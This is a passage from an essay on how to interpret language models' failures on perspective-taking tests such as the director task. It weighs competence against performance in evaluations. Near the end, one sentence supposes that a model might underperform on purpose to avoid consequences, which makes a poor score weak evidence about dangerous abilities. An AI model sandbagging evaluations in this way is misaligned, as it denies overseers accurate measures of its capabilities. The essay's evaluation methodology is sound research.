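| GPT-6 Sol | 6.5% | 52.5% | 0.9% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 37.3% | 78.3% | 7.9% |
| Grok 4.6 | 3.0% | 2.4% | not tested |
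| Qwen3.8-27B | 24.9% | 41.8% | 2.5% |
| Muse Glimmer-30B | 20.8% | 20.4% | 18.1% |

Asking what the director could see made seven of the nine models more likely to choose the block she could not see. The six GPT models still described her view correctly in about nine in ten replies. A tenth model, GPT-6 Astra, the most capable in its family, received only the version with the question and chose the hidden block in 2 of 800 replies.

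Guo and colleagues think the question changes how a model interprets the request. They compare this to surveys in which people rate their relationship and then their life as a whole. When the two questions are presented as a pair, people tend to take the second to be about the rest of their life, because they have already rated the relationship. Similarly, a model that has just described the director's view might take "Which number will you move?" as a question about its own view.

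They tested this by changing the questions. When the first question was how many blocks were on the table, instead of what the director could see, the error rate changed by at most 5.4 percentage points in five GPT models, so merely asking a first question doesn't cause the effect. When the second question was which block the director *meant*, asking about her view first raised errors by at most 3.6 points. Changing "Which number will you move?" to "Which number does the director want you to move?" cut errors by 12 to 76 points in the six GPT models.

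These results fit the explanation well. The effect also depends on asking about the director's view, not merely on including it in the prompt. When the researchers told four models which blocks she could see, only GPT-6 Sol made more errors.

### How far unclear instructions explain the errors

A speaker can refer to something she cannot see if she knows it is there. The basic prompt explained when the director could see a block, but did not state that she knew nothing about the hidden block or would ask only for blocks she could see. In the human experiments, the procedure made clear that only shared objects were part of the game.

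Guo and colleagues therefore added a sentence explaining both points, and the last column of the table shows the results. In fewer than 1% of replies, the model now described the director's view correctly but still chose the hidden block. Asking about her view also no longer had much effect on the three models they checked.

With the full added sentence, a model could skip the hidden block simply because the director's words refer only to blocks she can see. It would not have to think about what she knows, like the people who followed a rule about barriers in Apperly's experiment. But the researchers also tested the two halves of the sentence separately. With the first half alone, the models were told only that the director did not know about the blocks she could not see, so they still had to work out what this meant for her request. The share of replies with a correct description but the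 wrong choice fell from 81.6% to 0.4% in GPT-5.6 Terra, and from 50.0% to 0.8% in GPT-6 Sol. It fell to zero in GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, but remained at 16.3% in GPT-5.6 Luna and 6.1% in GPT-6 Luna. So most of these models could make the inference once they knew that the director was unaware of the block.

Even with the full explanation, the GPT models chose the right block in only 53% to 96% of replies. In most of the remaining errors, they chose the visible block with the highest number painted on it. They apparently took "largest" to mean the largest number, a mistake unrelated to anyone's point of view.

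The October study explains its own errors well, but the same explanation doesn't work for the August errors. In August, the models chose the hidden block most often when they weren't asked about the director's view, and asking usually helped. GPT-5.5, which was tested in both studies, was right in none of the 12 August scenes and in 92.9% of the October replies when given only the instruction.

Something about the August test must have made it much harder for this model. Guo and colleagues mention differences in the scenes, the labels and the wording, but their data cannot show which mattered. Reasoning may have mattered too, because the October models worked through the problem before answering, while the August results are for models that did not. The missing explanation might still have contributed in August, but it cannot have caused the errors by itself, since it was also missing from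 the October prompt that GPT-5.5 handled so well.

Earlier models made many errors even with clearer instructions. In *Visuospatial Perspective Taking in Multimodal Language Models*, Prunty, Zhang and colleagues (2026) showed four OpenAI models a grid of 16 slots, some with opaque backs, and had a user on the other side ask for an object. They told the models in one version of the instructions that the user could see the object, and in another that the user had never seen the grid before and did not know where anything was.

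The researchers generated 8,000 grids and presented each both as a picture and as a text table. OpenAI's o3 was right 98% of the time when no hidden object fitted the request, but only 59% of the time when one did. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 61% to 20%. Averaged across the four models, accuracy on the text tables fell from 95% to 42%, even though the tables marked every hidden slot as blocked. So the models did not fail just because they had trouble seeing which slots were closed.

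This is good evidence that unclear instructions do not explain every error, although o3 is much older than the models in the October study. But when no hidden object fitted the request, o3 was right more than 96% of the time on trials that asked for the "rightmost" object from the user's point of view, which requires swapping left and right. Similarly, Legg and colleagues found that people made no more errors when the director's view was harder to work out.

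### Failing to work out a view and failing to use it

A model can choose the hidden block because it wrongly identifies the block as visible to the director. A reminder to use her view would not correct this error. The written reasoning of two models in the October study suggests that they often made it.

After the question about the director's view, Muse Glimmer-30B chose the hidden block in 163 replies, and in 160 of them its reasoning treated the block as visible to her. This also explains why the extra sentence hardly helped it. In 318 of 334 such replies from Qwen3.8-27B, the reasoning correctly treated the block as hidden from her, and Qwen usually chose it because it was the largest block in the model's own view. Without the question about her view, however, Qwen's reasoning treated the hidden block as visible to her in 114 of 199 wrong choices. The question seems to have corrected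 many of Qwen's mistakes about her view while causing it to misinterpret the request.

Both kinds of failure may also lie behind the results of a much larger study. *Egocentric Bias in Vision-Language Models* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 103 models with pictures of a toy monkey on the other side of a card with characters such as "81" on it. The models chose what the monkey saw from four options. In this example, "18" was correct, "81" repeated the model's own view, "78" looked similar to the correct answer, and "87" was unrelated. The test used 28 strings of characters, each with the options in 12 orders.

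Only 8.96% of answers were correct, well below the 25% expected from guessing. The models answered from their own view in 75.88% of all answers, or about 83% of the wrong ones.

The researchers then gave 24 of the models two simpler tasks with the same pictures. The models recognised that the monkey's view differed from their own 90.4% of the time. But when asked to rotate the characters, they were right 26.1% of the time, barely better than guessing. They scored 10.3% on the full task.

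Wang, Li and colleagues overstate what the average model can do when they conclude that the models have the necessary abilities but cannot combine them. A model that cannot rotate the characters cannot work out the monkey's view, even if it understands that the view is different. Models that were better at rotating characters also tended to do better on the full task (a correlation of 0.75), while recognising that the views differed had almost no correlation with performance on it (0.01).

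The conclusion is more plausible for the strongest models. Qwen2.5-VL-72B always recognised that the views differed and could rotate 50.5% of the strings, but it gave the monkey's view correctly only 33.9% of the time. Poor rotation also doesn't explain why so many models chose "81", since a model that recognises that the views differ can rule out that answer and guess among the other three. Some of these errors may therefore come from failing to use the fact that the views differ.

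The test may have confused the models. According to the paper, the card stands upright and the monkey faces its back. Someone in the monkey's place would see the back of the card, or perhaps a mirror image if the print showed through. But the answers scored as correct are what someone would see from across a table if the card were lying flat. For example, the expected answer for "pond" is "puod", the word turned upside down rather than mirrored. The paper reports no results from people, who might also have found the question puzzling.

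Prunty's team found clearer evidence that models have trouble working out how things look from another person's position. In their second test, models saw a room from above, with a person in it and a symbol such as a 6 or a 9 on the floor, and had to say how the symbol looked to the person. o3 was right about 60% of the time when the person's view was close to its own and 72% when it was nearly opposite, but only 33% to 37% at angles in between. Prunty and colleagues suggest that the model used a shortcut, such as turning a 6 into a 9 whenever the person faced the other way, which works for opposite views but not for a quarter turn.

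Some models could not reliably tell which way the person was facing. GPT-4o-mini was right only 44% of the time when asked for the colour of the wall in front of the person, even after the researchers excluded pictures in which the person faced a corner. Errors like these are weak evidence of whether a model uses a person's view once it has worked it out.

### Comparing the models with people

The models that choose the hidden block make the same error as the listener who reaches for the smallest candle. Both people and models do better with suitable help, though they seem to need different amounts.

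In the torch experiment, people who were told that the director could not ask for hidden objects, but who got no worked example, still chose a hidden object on 56% of critical trials. A similar explanation, also without an example, reduced GPT-5.6 Terra's errors from about 90% to 1.5%. This might suggest that people find it harder than the model does to work out how the director's ignorance affects what her words mean.

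But the conditions were very different. The people heard the explanation once, before a session of about 20 minutes. Wang and colleagues gave them 128 instructions and four seconds to respond to each. The model received the explanation again with every request, had three or four blocks to consider, and could reason before answering, so it had no opportunity to forget the explanation or overlook it in a hurry. A fairer comparison would give people the same reminder before every instruction, or give a model one explanation at the start of a long session.

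The errors are also distributed differently among people and models. In one part of Legg's experiment, people made egocentric errors on an average of 10.4% of trials, with a standard deviation of 20.8 percentage points. A spread that large around such a low average means that most people made few or no errors, while a few made many. In the August study, eight of the nine models were wrong almost every time, and the ninth was never wrong.

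Part of this contrast arises because Zhang and colleagues scored each scene by the majority of three attempts, which pushes scores towards the extremes. A model that is right on 30% of attempts at a scene will be right on most of the three only about 22% of the time. The October study counted every reply and found many rates in between, such as 52.5% for GPT-6 Sol. Legg's figure also describes differences between individuals, whereas hundreds of replies from GPT-6 Sol are more like hundreds of trials with one person.

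Even a much closer match in error rates would not show that people and models err for the same reason. Hu and colleagues give an example about passing a test, in which an engineer hears about the mirror test and programs a robot to raise its arm to its forehead whenever it detects a red dot. The robot behaves like a child who sees in the mirror that she has a dot on her forehead, but it has not recognised itself, and its success does not make the test useless for children.

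Failures can also have different causes. Muse Glimmer chose the hidden block because it wrongly treated the block as visible to the director, while Qwen often chose it because it interpreted the request from its own viewpoint. Keysar's listeners may have started from their own view and failed to correct it, or they may have trusted the director to choose her words carefully. An observer who saw only the chosen objects could not tell these causes apart.

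Delays and eye movements provide other evidence about people. Written reasoning is the nearest equivalent for models, but it is not always reliable, and it was available for only two of the ten models in the October study.

Testing people on the paired prompts from that study could provide a more direct comparison, but nobody has yet checked whether they respond the same way. If people reached for the hidden object more often after saying what the director could see, their errors might partly come from the same misreading of the request. If saying this first reduced their errors, as a reminder normally would, that would be evidence of a different cause.

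## What passing or failing a test shows about an ability

Suppose a psychologist does not know whether a listener has theory of mind, and she sees him take the hidden object in one trial of the director task. How much this should change her opinion depends on how often people who have the ability make the same error. If they almost never make it, he probably lacks the ability, but if they make it about half the time, she has learned little.

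In the experiment with the torches, Wang and colleagues tested young adults, nearly all of whom presumably had the ability. The listeners chose the hidden object on 55.84% of critical trials when the experimenter only told them to consider the director's perspective, and on 5.48% after a worked example.

### What one error shows

Suppose a listener is equally likely to have the ability or lack it, and that listeners without it always err because they take whatever best fits the words. If 1,000 listeners with the ability and 1,000 without it each do one trial under the plain instructions, about 558 of those with the ability err, as do all 1,000 of the others. About 36% of the listeners who err therefore have the ability. After the worked example, only about 55 of the listeners with the ability err, so they make up about 5% of those who err.

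If *e* is the error rate among people who have the ability, the sum is:

chance that he has the ability after one error = *e* ÷ (*e* + 1)

The same error therefore lowers the probability from 50% to 36% in one case and to 5% in the other. A tester who wants to know whether an ability is missing should make the test as easy as she can without giving away the answer.

These assumptions are crude. Even odds of having the ability might be reasonable for a young child, but they are too low for an adult. If 99 adults in 100 have the ability, there is still a 98% chance that an adult who errs once under the plain instructions has it, and an 84% chance that one who errs after the worked example does. This is why people who see an adult reach for the wrong torch don't conclude that he is unaware that other people have minds.

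The error rates also vary between experiments. They were 37.67% and 9.05% in the second torch experiment, and using those rates would change the 36% to 27% and the 5% to 8%.

A more serious weakness is that people differ so much. Under the plain instructions, the listeners' individual error rates had a standard deviation of 34 percentage points. If everyone had been equally likely to err, chance would have produced a standard deviation of about 12 points over 16 trials. So some listeners must have erred nearly every time and others hardly at all.

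This variation matters little when a listener about whom the psychologist knows nothing else errs once, but it matters a great deal when he errs again. If all listeners with the ability had the same error rate, a second error under the plain instructions would lower the probability that he has the ability from 36% to 24%. With the spread that Wang and colleagues found, it falls only to about 30%, because someone who has erred once probably errs often. If one in ten people with the ability erred every time under these instructions, no number of errors could bring the probability below about 9%. The psychologist would then learn more by changing the conditions than by repeating the test.

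### What one right answer shows

A listener can answer correctly without having the ability. He might guess, or he might skip every blocked slot without thinking about the director, as the worked example may have taught some listeners to do. A single right answer would prove that he had the ability only if people without it always answered wrongly.

Suppose that people without the ability choose the right torch 20% of the time under the plain instructions and 80% of the time after the worked example. The odds that a person has the ability are still even before the test.

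| Chance that the listener has the ability | After one error | After one right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Plain instructions, no other way to pass | 36% | 100% |
| Worked example, no other way to pass | 5% | 100% |
| Plain instructions, others pass 20% of the time | 41% | 69% |
| Worked example, others pass 80% of the time | 22% | 54% |

In the last row, a right answer raises the probability that the person has the ability only from 50% to 54%. Help makes an error more informative if it removes obstacles for people who have the ability, but it makes a right answer less informative if it also lets people without the ability pass. Most attempts to bring out a hidden ability probably do some of both.

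The horse Clever Hans is the classic case of a tester giving help without knowing it. Computer scientist Melanie Mitchell retells his story in *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*, an essay based on her 2025 lecture. Hans answered arithmetic questions by tapping a hoof, even without his trainer present, and a 1904 study concluded that his abilities were genuine. The psychologist Oscar Pfungst then showed that Hans failed when he couldn't see the questioner's face or when the questioner didn't know the answer. Hans had learned to stop tapping when the questioner's expression changed, and Pfungst found that his own expression changed even when he tried to keep his face still. Someone writing a prompt for a language model can also give away the answer without realizing it.

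Mitchell's group found a way to check how a model reached a right answer. They used puzzles in which a few pairs of coloured grids illustrate a rule that the solver must apply to a new grid, and they asked for the rule as well as the finished grid. When people got the grid right, they stated the intended rule about 90% of the time, compared with about 70% for three leading reasoning models. In the remaining cases, the models gave a rule that was wrong or that fitted the examples without capturing the intended idea. Some of their rules referred to the numbers that stood for colours in the text version of the puzzles, which people never saw.

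The same models did badly when they received the puzzles as pictures, but in some cases they stated the intended rule and then failed to apply it because they had misjudged the size of the grid. Scoring only whether the grids were correct would therefore overstate how well the models grasped the rules in the text version and understate it in the picture version.

### How often a capable machine would fail

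To work out what an error shows, a tester needs to know how often test-takers who have the ability make that error. Psychologists can measure this in people by testing adults who plainly have the ability. But there is no group of language models that everyone agrees has theory of mind, so nobody knows how often a model that has it would fail the director task. Much of the dispute about failing models is about this unknown rate.

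The psychologist Chaz Firestone, in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (2020), argued that when researchers see a machine make a bizarre mistake, they tend to infer that it processes the world quite differently from people. He points out that psychologists would not reason this way about babies. A baby drops her favourite toy as if she had no idea that it would fall, but her grip may just be poor. When researchers use a puppet show instead, which requires no grip, babies stare longer at an object that floats in mid-air than at one resting on a surface.

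Firestone gives a similar example about programs that classify pictures. Some of them call a meaningless pattern of bars and swirls a "crossword puzzle", a label no person would volunteer. But the programs have to choose from a fixed list of labels, so they cannot answer "some vertical bars on a swirling background". When Zhou and Firestone gave people the same restriction, with labels such as "crossword puzzle", "bagel" and "starfish", people agreed with the programs more often than chance would predict.

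He recommends "species-fair" comparisons. Researchers can give the machine a human limitation, such as blurred vision, or give people one of the machine's limitations. Where neither makes sense, they can adapt the task separately for people and machines, as psychologists do when they reward rats with water and adults with money.

Tests of grammar show how much it can matter to give people and models comparable preparation. In a sentence like "The keys that the man near the cabinets holds are rusty", the verb "are" has to agree with "keys", despite the words between them. Researchers reported in 2022 that people handled difficult sentences of this kind better than language models did. According to Millière and Rathkopf, Andrew Lampinen noticed that the people had received instructions, training and feedback, while the models had no indication of what the task was. When he added a few examples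 to the models' prompts, the models did as well as people or better, even on sentences with deeper nesting than the people had faced.

The examples may have taught the models something about the grammar as well as showing them the task. But the training that people received may have done the same, so the original comparison cannot show that people have an ability the models lack.

Millière and Rathkopf describe two further reasons why a capable model might fail. First, it may not have been able to do enough computation. Researchers can choose how many times one experimental model repeats its internal processing before it answers. When it had to complete a sentence about someone who put glow sticks in jars and "had to get larger jars because the ____ were too big", it favoured "jars" after a few repetitions and "glow sticks" after more. Second, another process inside the model may interfere.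 Small networks that learn a kind of addition can develop a general method but still give wrong answers, because sums they memorised earlier interfere with it.

People also fail more often than such comparisons tend to assume. In *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence*, the philosopher Cameron Buckner argues that critics score machines against an inflated idea of human competence. Anyone who expects a system with theory of mind never to choose the hidden object holds it to this inflated standard, since young adults chose that object more than half the time under the plain instructions.

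### Looking for competence behind the answers

If a model's answers are an unreliable guide to what it can do, researchers might look at the probabilities it assigns to every possible next word. In *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models*, Hu and Levy (2023) compared these probabilities with models' answers to questions about language.

For example, a researcher can give a model the words "The keys to the cabinet" and compare the probabilities of "are" and "is" as the next word. She can also quote the same words and ask the model which word is most likely to come next. The two methods would give matching results if the model understood the question perfectly. The results did not match for the six models Hu and Levy tested, and measuring the probabilities directly usually gave results that were as good or better. The methods agreed less when the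 question differed more from predicting the next word.

Hu and Levy concluded that a wrong answer to such a question is not conclusive evidence that a model lacks the grammatical knowledge. They suggested that a model's competence might correspond to the probabilities it gives to sentences, and its performance to its replies to prompts. The models they tested are now old (the largest was a version of GPT-3.5), but the argument does not depend on how good they were.

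A year later, *Large Language Models as Neurolinguistic Subjects* (He, Nie and colleagues, 2024) argued that even the probabilities a model assigns to sentences can hide what it knows. The researchers recorded the numbers inside three families of small models as the models read pairs of sentences such as "The cats annoy Tim" and "The cats annoys Tim". They then trained a simple program to tell from these numbers which sentences were acceptable. On syntax, this method scored 97%, while asking the models scored 56.1%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Measuring sentence probabilities gave results in between.

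Each method seems to find more competence than the last, which is a reason to be cautious about the word "competence". The simple program learned from labelled examples, so some of its success may come from that training rather than from the network. To allow for this, He and colleagues also trained it on random numbers and lowered the scores if it did well on those. But Millière and Rathkopf note that information researchers can read from a network sometimes contributes little to what the network does. If an ability means being able to do something under suitable conditions, information that never influences any answer isn't an ability. A listener whose brain registered the panels, but who could never use this to interpret the director, would lack the ability that the director task requires.

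### What it means for a model to be able to do something

In *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, the philosophers Harding and Sharadin (2024) try to define "capability" in a way that testers could apply. They begin with the idea that a model can do something if it does it reliably under at least one set of conditions, including the prompt and the method for turning the model's probabilities into words. Under this definition, a model can have an ability that a poor prompt fails to bring out, but successes that have nothing to do with the ability also count. If a prompt tells the model to answer 57 whatever the question and then asks for 23 + 34, the model will get it right without doing the addition.

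They therefore add trying as a requirement. A model can do something, in their view, if there are circumstances in which it reliably succeeds when it tries. A model "tries" to add numbers if the best explanation of its answer is that the answer is directed at adding them. They don't mean that the model has intentions.

One way to test whether a model is adding when it answers "What is 23 + 34?" is to change the question. If it is adding, its answer should change when 23 becomes 24 and stay the same when the question is reworded as "What is the sum of 23 and 34?" A model instructed to answer 57 fails this test because it would still answer 57 after the numbers changed.

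In the director task, a tester could remove the panel that hides the smallest candle from the director. This should change which candle the listener chooses, while painting the panel another colour should not. A listener who ignores every blocked slot would also pass this test, so the tester needs a case in which that rule gives a different answer. She might leave the panel in place but let the director look behind it before the game. "The small candle" could then mean the hidden one, and only a listener who considered what the director knew would realise this.

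A listener who ignores the director's view would choose the same candle with or without the panel. By Harding and Sharadin's test, he was not trying to use her view, so his egocentric error does not count against his ability to use it. His errors show how seldom he tries, which Harding and Sharadin recommend measuring separately. They think that training a model to refuse harmful requests likewise works mostly by making it try less often, not by removing the ability.

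However, a tester who discards every answer that doesn't look like an attempt may have very few left. Harding and Sharadin warn against claiming an ability on such a narrow basis. They also accept that behavioural tests cannot distinguish two abilities that would produce the same answers under all conditions.

### When every failure has an excuse

A sceptic can object that these defences make it impossible to show that a model lacks an ability. On Harding and Sharadin's definition, a model has an ability if it succeeds under one set of suitable conditions, and nobody can try every prompt. Whenever a model fails, its defenders can say that the question was confusing, that the model needed more time, or that it wasn't trying. They still count its successes as evidence of the ability, so no test result could change their minds.

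The objection becomes stronger when the success depends on a prompt. A student who solves a problem once she has pen and paper could plausibly have done the reasoning all along, but one who first reads most of the solution may have been able to supply only the last line. A prompt that tells a model to work out what each character is aware of may supply the step that the model could not take by itself. Adults pass false-belief tests and get through ordinary conversations without such hints, which is separate evidence that they have the ability. If a model succeeds only after a hint, that success is the only evidence that it had the ability beforehand.

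A dispute about analogies illustrates the sceptic's worry. In one kind of problem, *abc* changes to *abd* and the solver must change *pqrs* in the same way. In 2023, Taylor Webb, Keith Holyoak and Hongjing Lu found that GPT-3 did as well as people, or nearly as well, on several sets of analogy problems. Mitchell and Martha Lewis then gave GPT models versions with a shuffled alphabet. People did about as well as before and the models did much worse, which suggested that the models had no general ability to reason by analogy. Webb's team replied that a shuffled alphabet requires the solver to count positions, and that models are bad at counting. Millière and Rathkopf think this could explain the gap. But almost any new version of a problem will include something that models are bad at, so a defender can always find such a reply.

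The objection is right about excuses that nobody tests, but the reply about counting can be tested. If counting is the only obstacle, a model that gets help only with counting should solve the shuffled problems about as well as the ordinary ones. If it still fails, counting doesn't fully explain the failure.

Psychologists have tested excuses like this for decades, and some claims have not held up. A 2007 study reported that babies prefer a puppet that helps another up a hill to one that pushes it down. In 2012, critics found that babies chose whichever scene included a bouncing puppet. The original study's first author replied in 2015 that the critics had changed the scenes in ways that might have hidden what the puppet was trying to do. The latest evidence, according to Mitchell, is a 2024 replication in which 37 laboratories tested many more babies and found no significant preference.

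Firestone does count some failures as evidence that an ability is missing. Chimpanzees raised among people do not learn to talk, but that may be only because they have the wrong vocal tract. Researchers therefore brought up a chimpanzee called Nim Chimpsky with a human family and taught him sign language. He learned some words and short phrases but never its grammar. Since signing does not depend on the vocal tract, this failure made it much more reasonable to conclude that chimpanzees lack the ability to learn language.

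For machines, Firestone gives the example of nine image-recognition networks that had to judge whether two simple shapes were the same or different. On one such problem, people needed six examples, while the best network was no better than chance after a million. Low visual acuity could not explain the networks' failure, and neither could the restricted choice of answers, since people had the same two options. Few explanations remained other than a lack of the ability, though Firestone allows that another test might still reveal it.

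### Evidence for a hidden ability

The same reasoning suggests what someone should have to show before claiming that a failing model has an ability after all.

A prompt should contain as little of the reasoning as possible. If a model improves after reading its own earlier answer about what Mary knows, that is fairly good evidence that it already had the ability, but the evidence would be much weaker if the prompt also fully explained how to use that answer. Harding and Sharadin suggest a similar measure for training. If a model succeeds after a very small amount of extra training, it probably had most of the ability already, and the amount needed might show how hard the ability is to bring out.

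Controls can show whether a hint has taught the model an answer instead of a way to find it. In the story about the mouldy chips, a hint might lead the model to say that Mary will pay. A tester could put the chips in a clear bag, so that Mary sees the mould, and give the model the same hint. If the model now answers that Mary will report the mould, it is probably using what she knows. The tester could also try an irrelevant hint of the same length, to check whether any extra text helps.

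The improvement should also persist when the question changes in ways that don't affect the right answer, such as new names, a new order or different wording. It should also carry over to other questions that need the same ability, but Llama's improvement after a worked example didn't carry over.

Each of these results would be harder to explain if the prompt had supplied the reasoning, though even together they would not prove that the model had the ability before the prompt. A failure on any of the tests would count against the claim that it did. Researchers can strengthen the test further by stating beforehand which explanations for failure they will accept. Otherwise they can dismiss any failure afterward by calling the test unfair.

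The same standard should apply to people. Listeners who had heard the worked example might have been thinking about the director, or they might just have been skipping blocked slots. A second game in which she sometimes knows what is behind the panel would help to show which they were doing.

### Best performance and reliable performance

Testers also disagree because they want to know different things. Someone who wants to know whether a model *could* help a criminal write convincing fraudulent emails needs to see its best performance. She should try many prompts, give it time to reason and perhaps train it a little, because a determined criminal might do the same. A single failure would not be reassuring. Harding and Sharadin point out that for harmful abilities, even an occasional success may be a concern. A model might also do badly on purpose if doing well would have consequences it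 was inclined to avoid, so a poor score is weak evidence that it lacks a dangerous ability.

Someone who wants to rely on a model needs to know how well and how often it uses an ability without being reminded. Knowing that it could do so with a better prompt is not enough. For example, a model that writes messages for a doctor has to consider what each patient already knows, without being asked about it each time.

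The usual tests of AI models show little about how reliably a model uses an ability. Mitchell notes that studies nearly always report only accuracy. They do not test how often a model gives the same answer when the prompt is repeated, or whether it still answers correctly when a question is changed in a way that would not affect people's answers.

Such checks matter because small error rates add up. If a model answers each question correctly 97% of the time and its errors are independent, it will get five in a row right only about 86% of the time.

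How much we can rely on a person or a model also depends on whether the errors are scattered or concentrated. After the worked example, listeners in the torch experiment were right on about 95% of critical trials. If all of them had been equally likely to err, only about 41% would have completed all 16 trials without a mistake. But a few people made most of the errors, so the true share was probably much higher, and most listeners were more reliable than the 95% average implies. A model that errs only on one kind of picture is likewise easier to use safely than one that makes the same number of errors at random, because users can learn when to check its answers.

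Asking a model what somebody knows is a particularly poor way to find out whether it will take that into account. Some models correctly identified what Mary didn't know but then did not use that information.

However, a test of whether people can rely on a model should sometimes include prompts. If a company adds the same reminder to every request, it should test the model with that reminder, since this is how people will use it. Harding and Sharadin make a similar point about abilities that a model has only in the setting where it works. A person who sorts genuine vases from forgeries by remembering every vase he has seen could do his job perfectly well in an auction house that sells only those vases, but he would be no use anywhere else. Similarly, a model that takes account of other people's knowledge only after a reminder will be unreliable wherever the reminder is missing.
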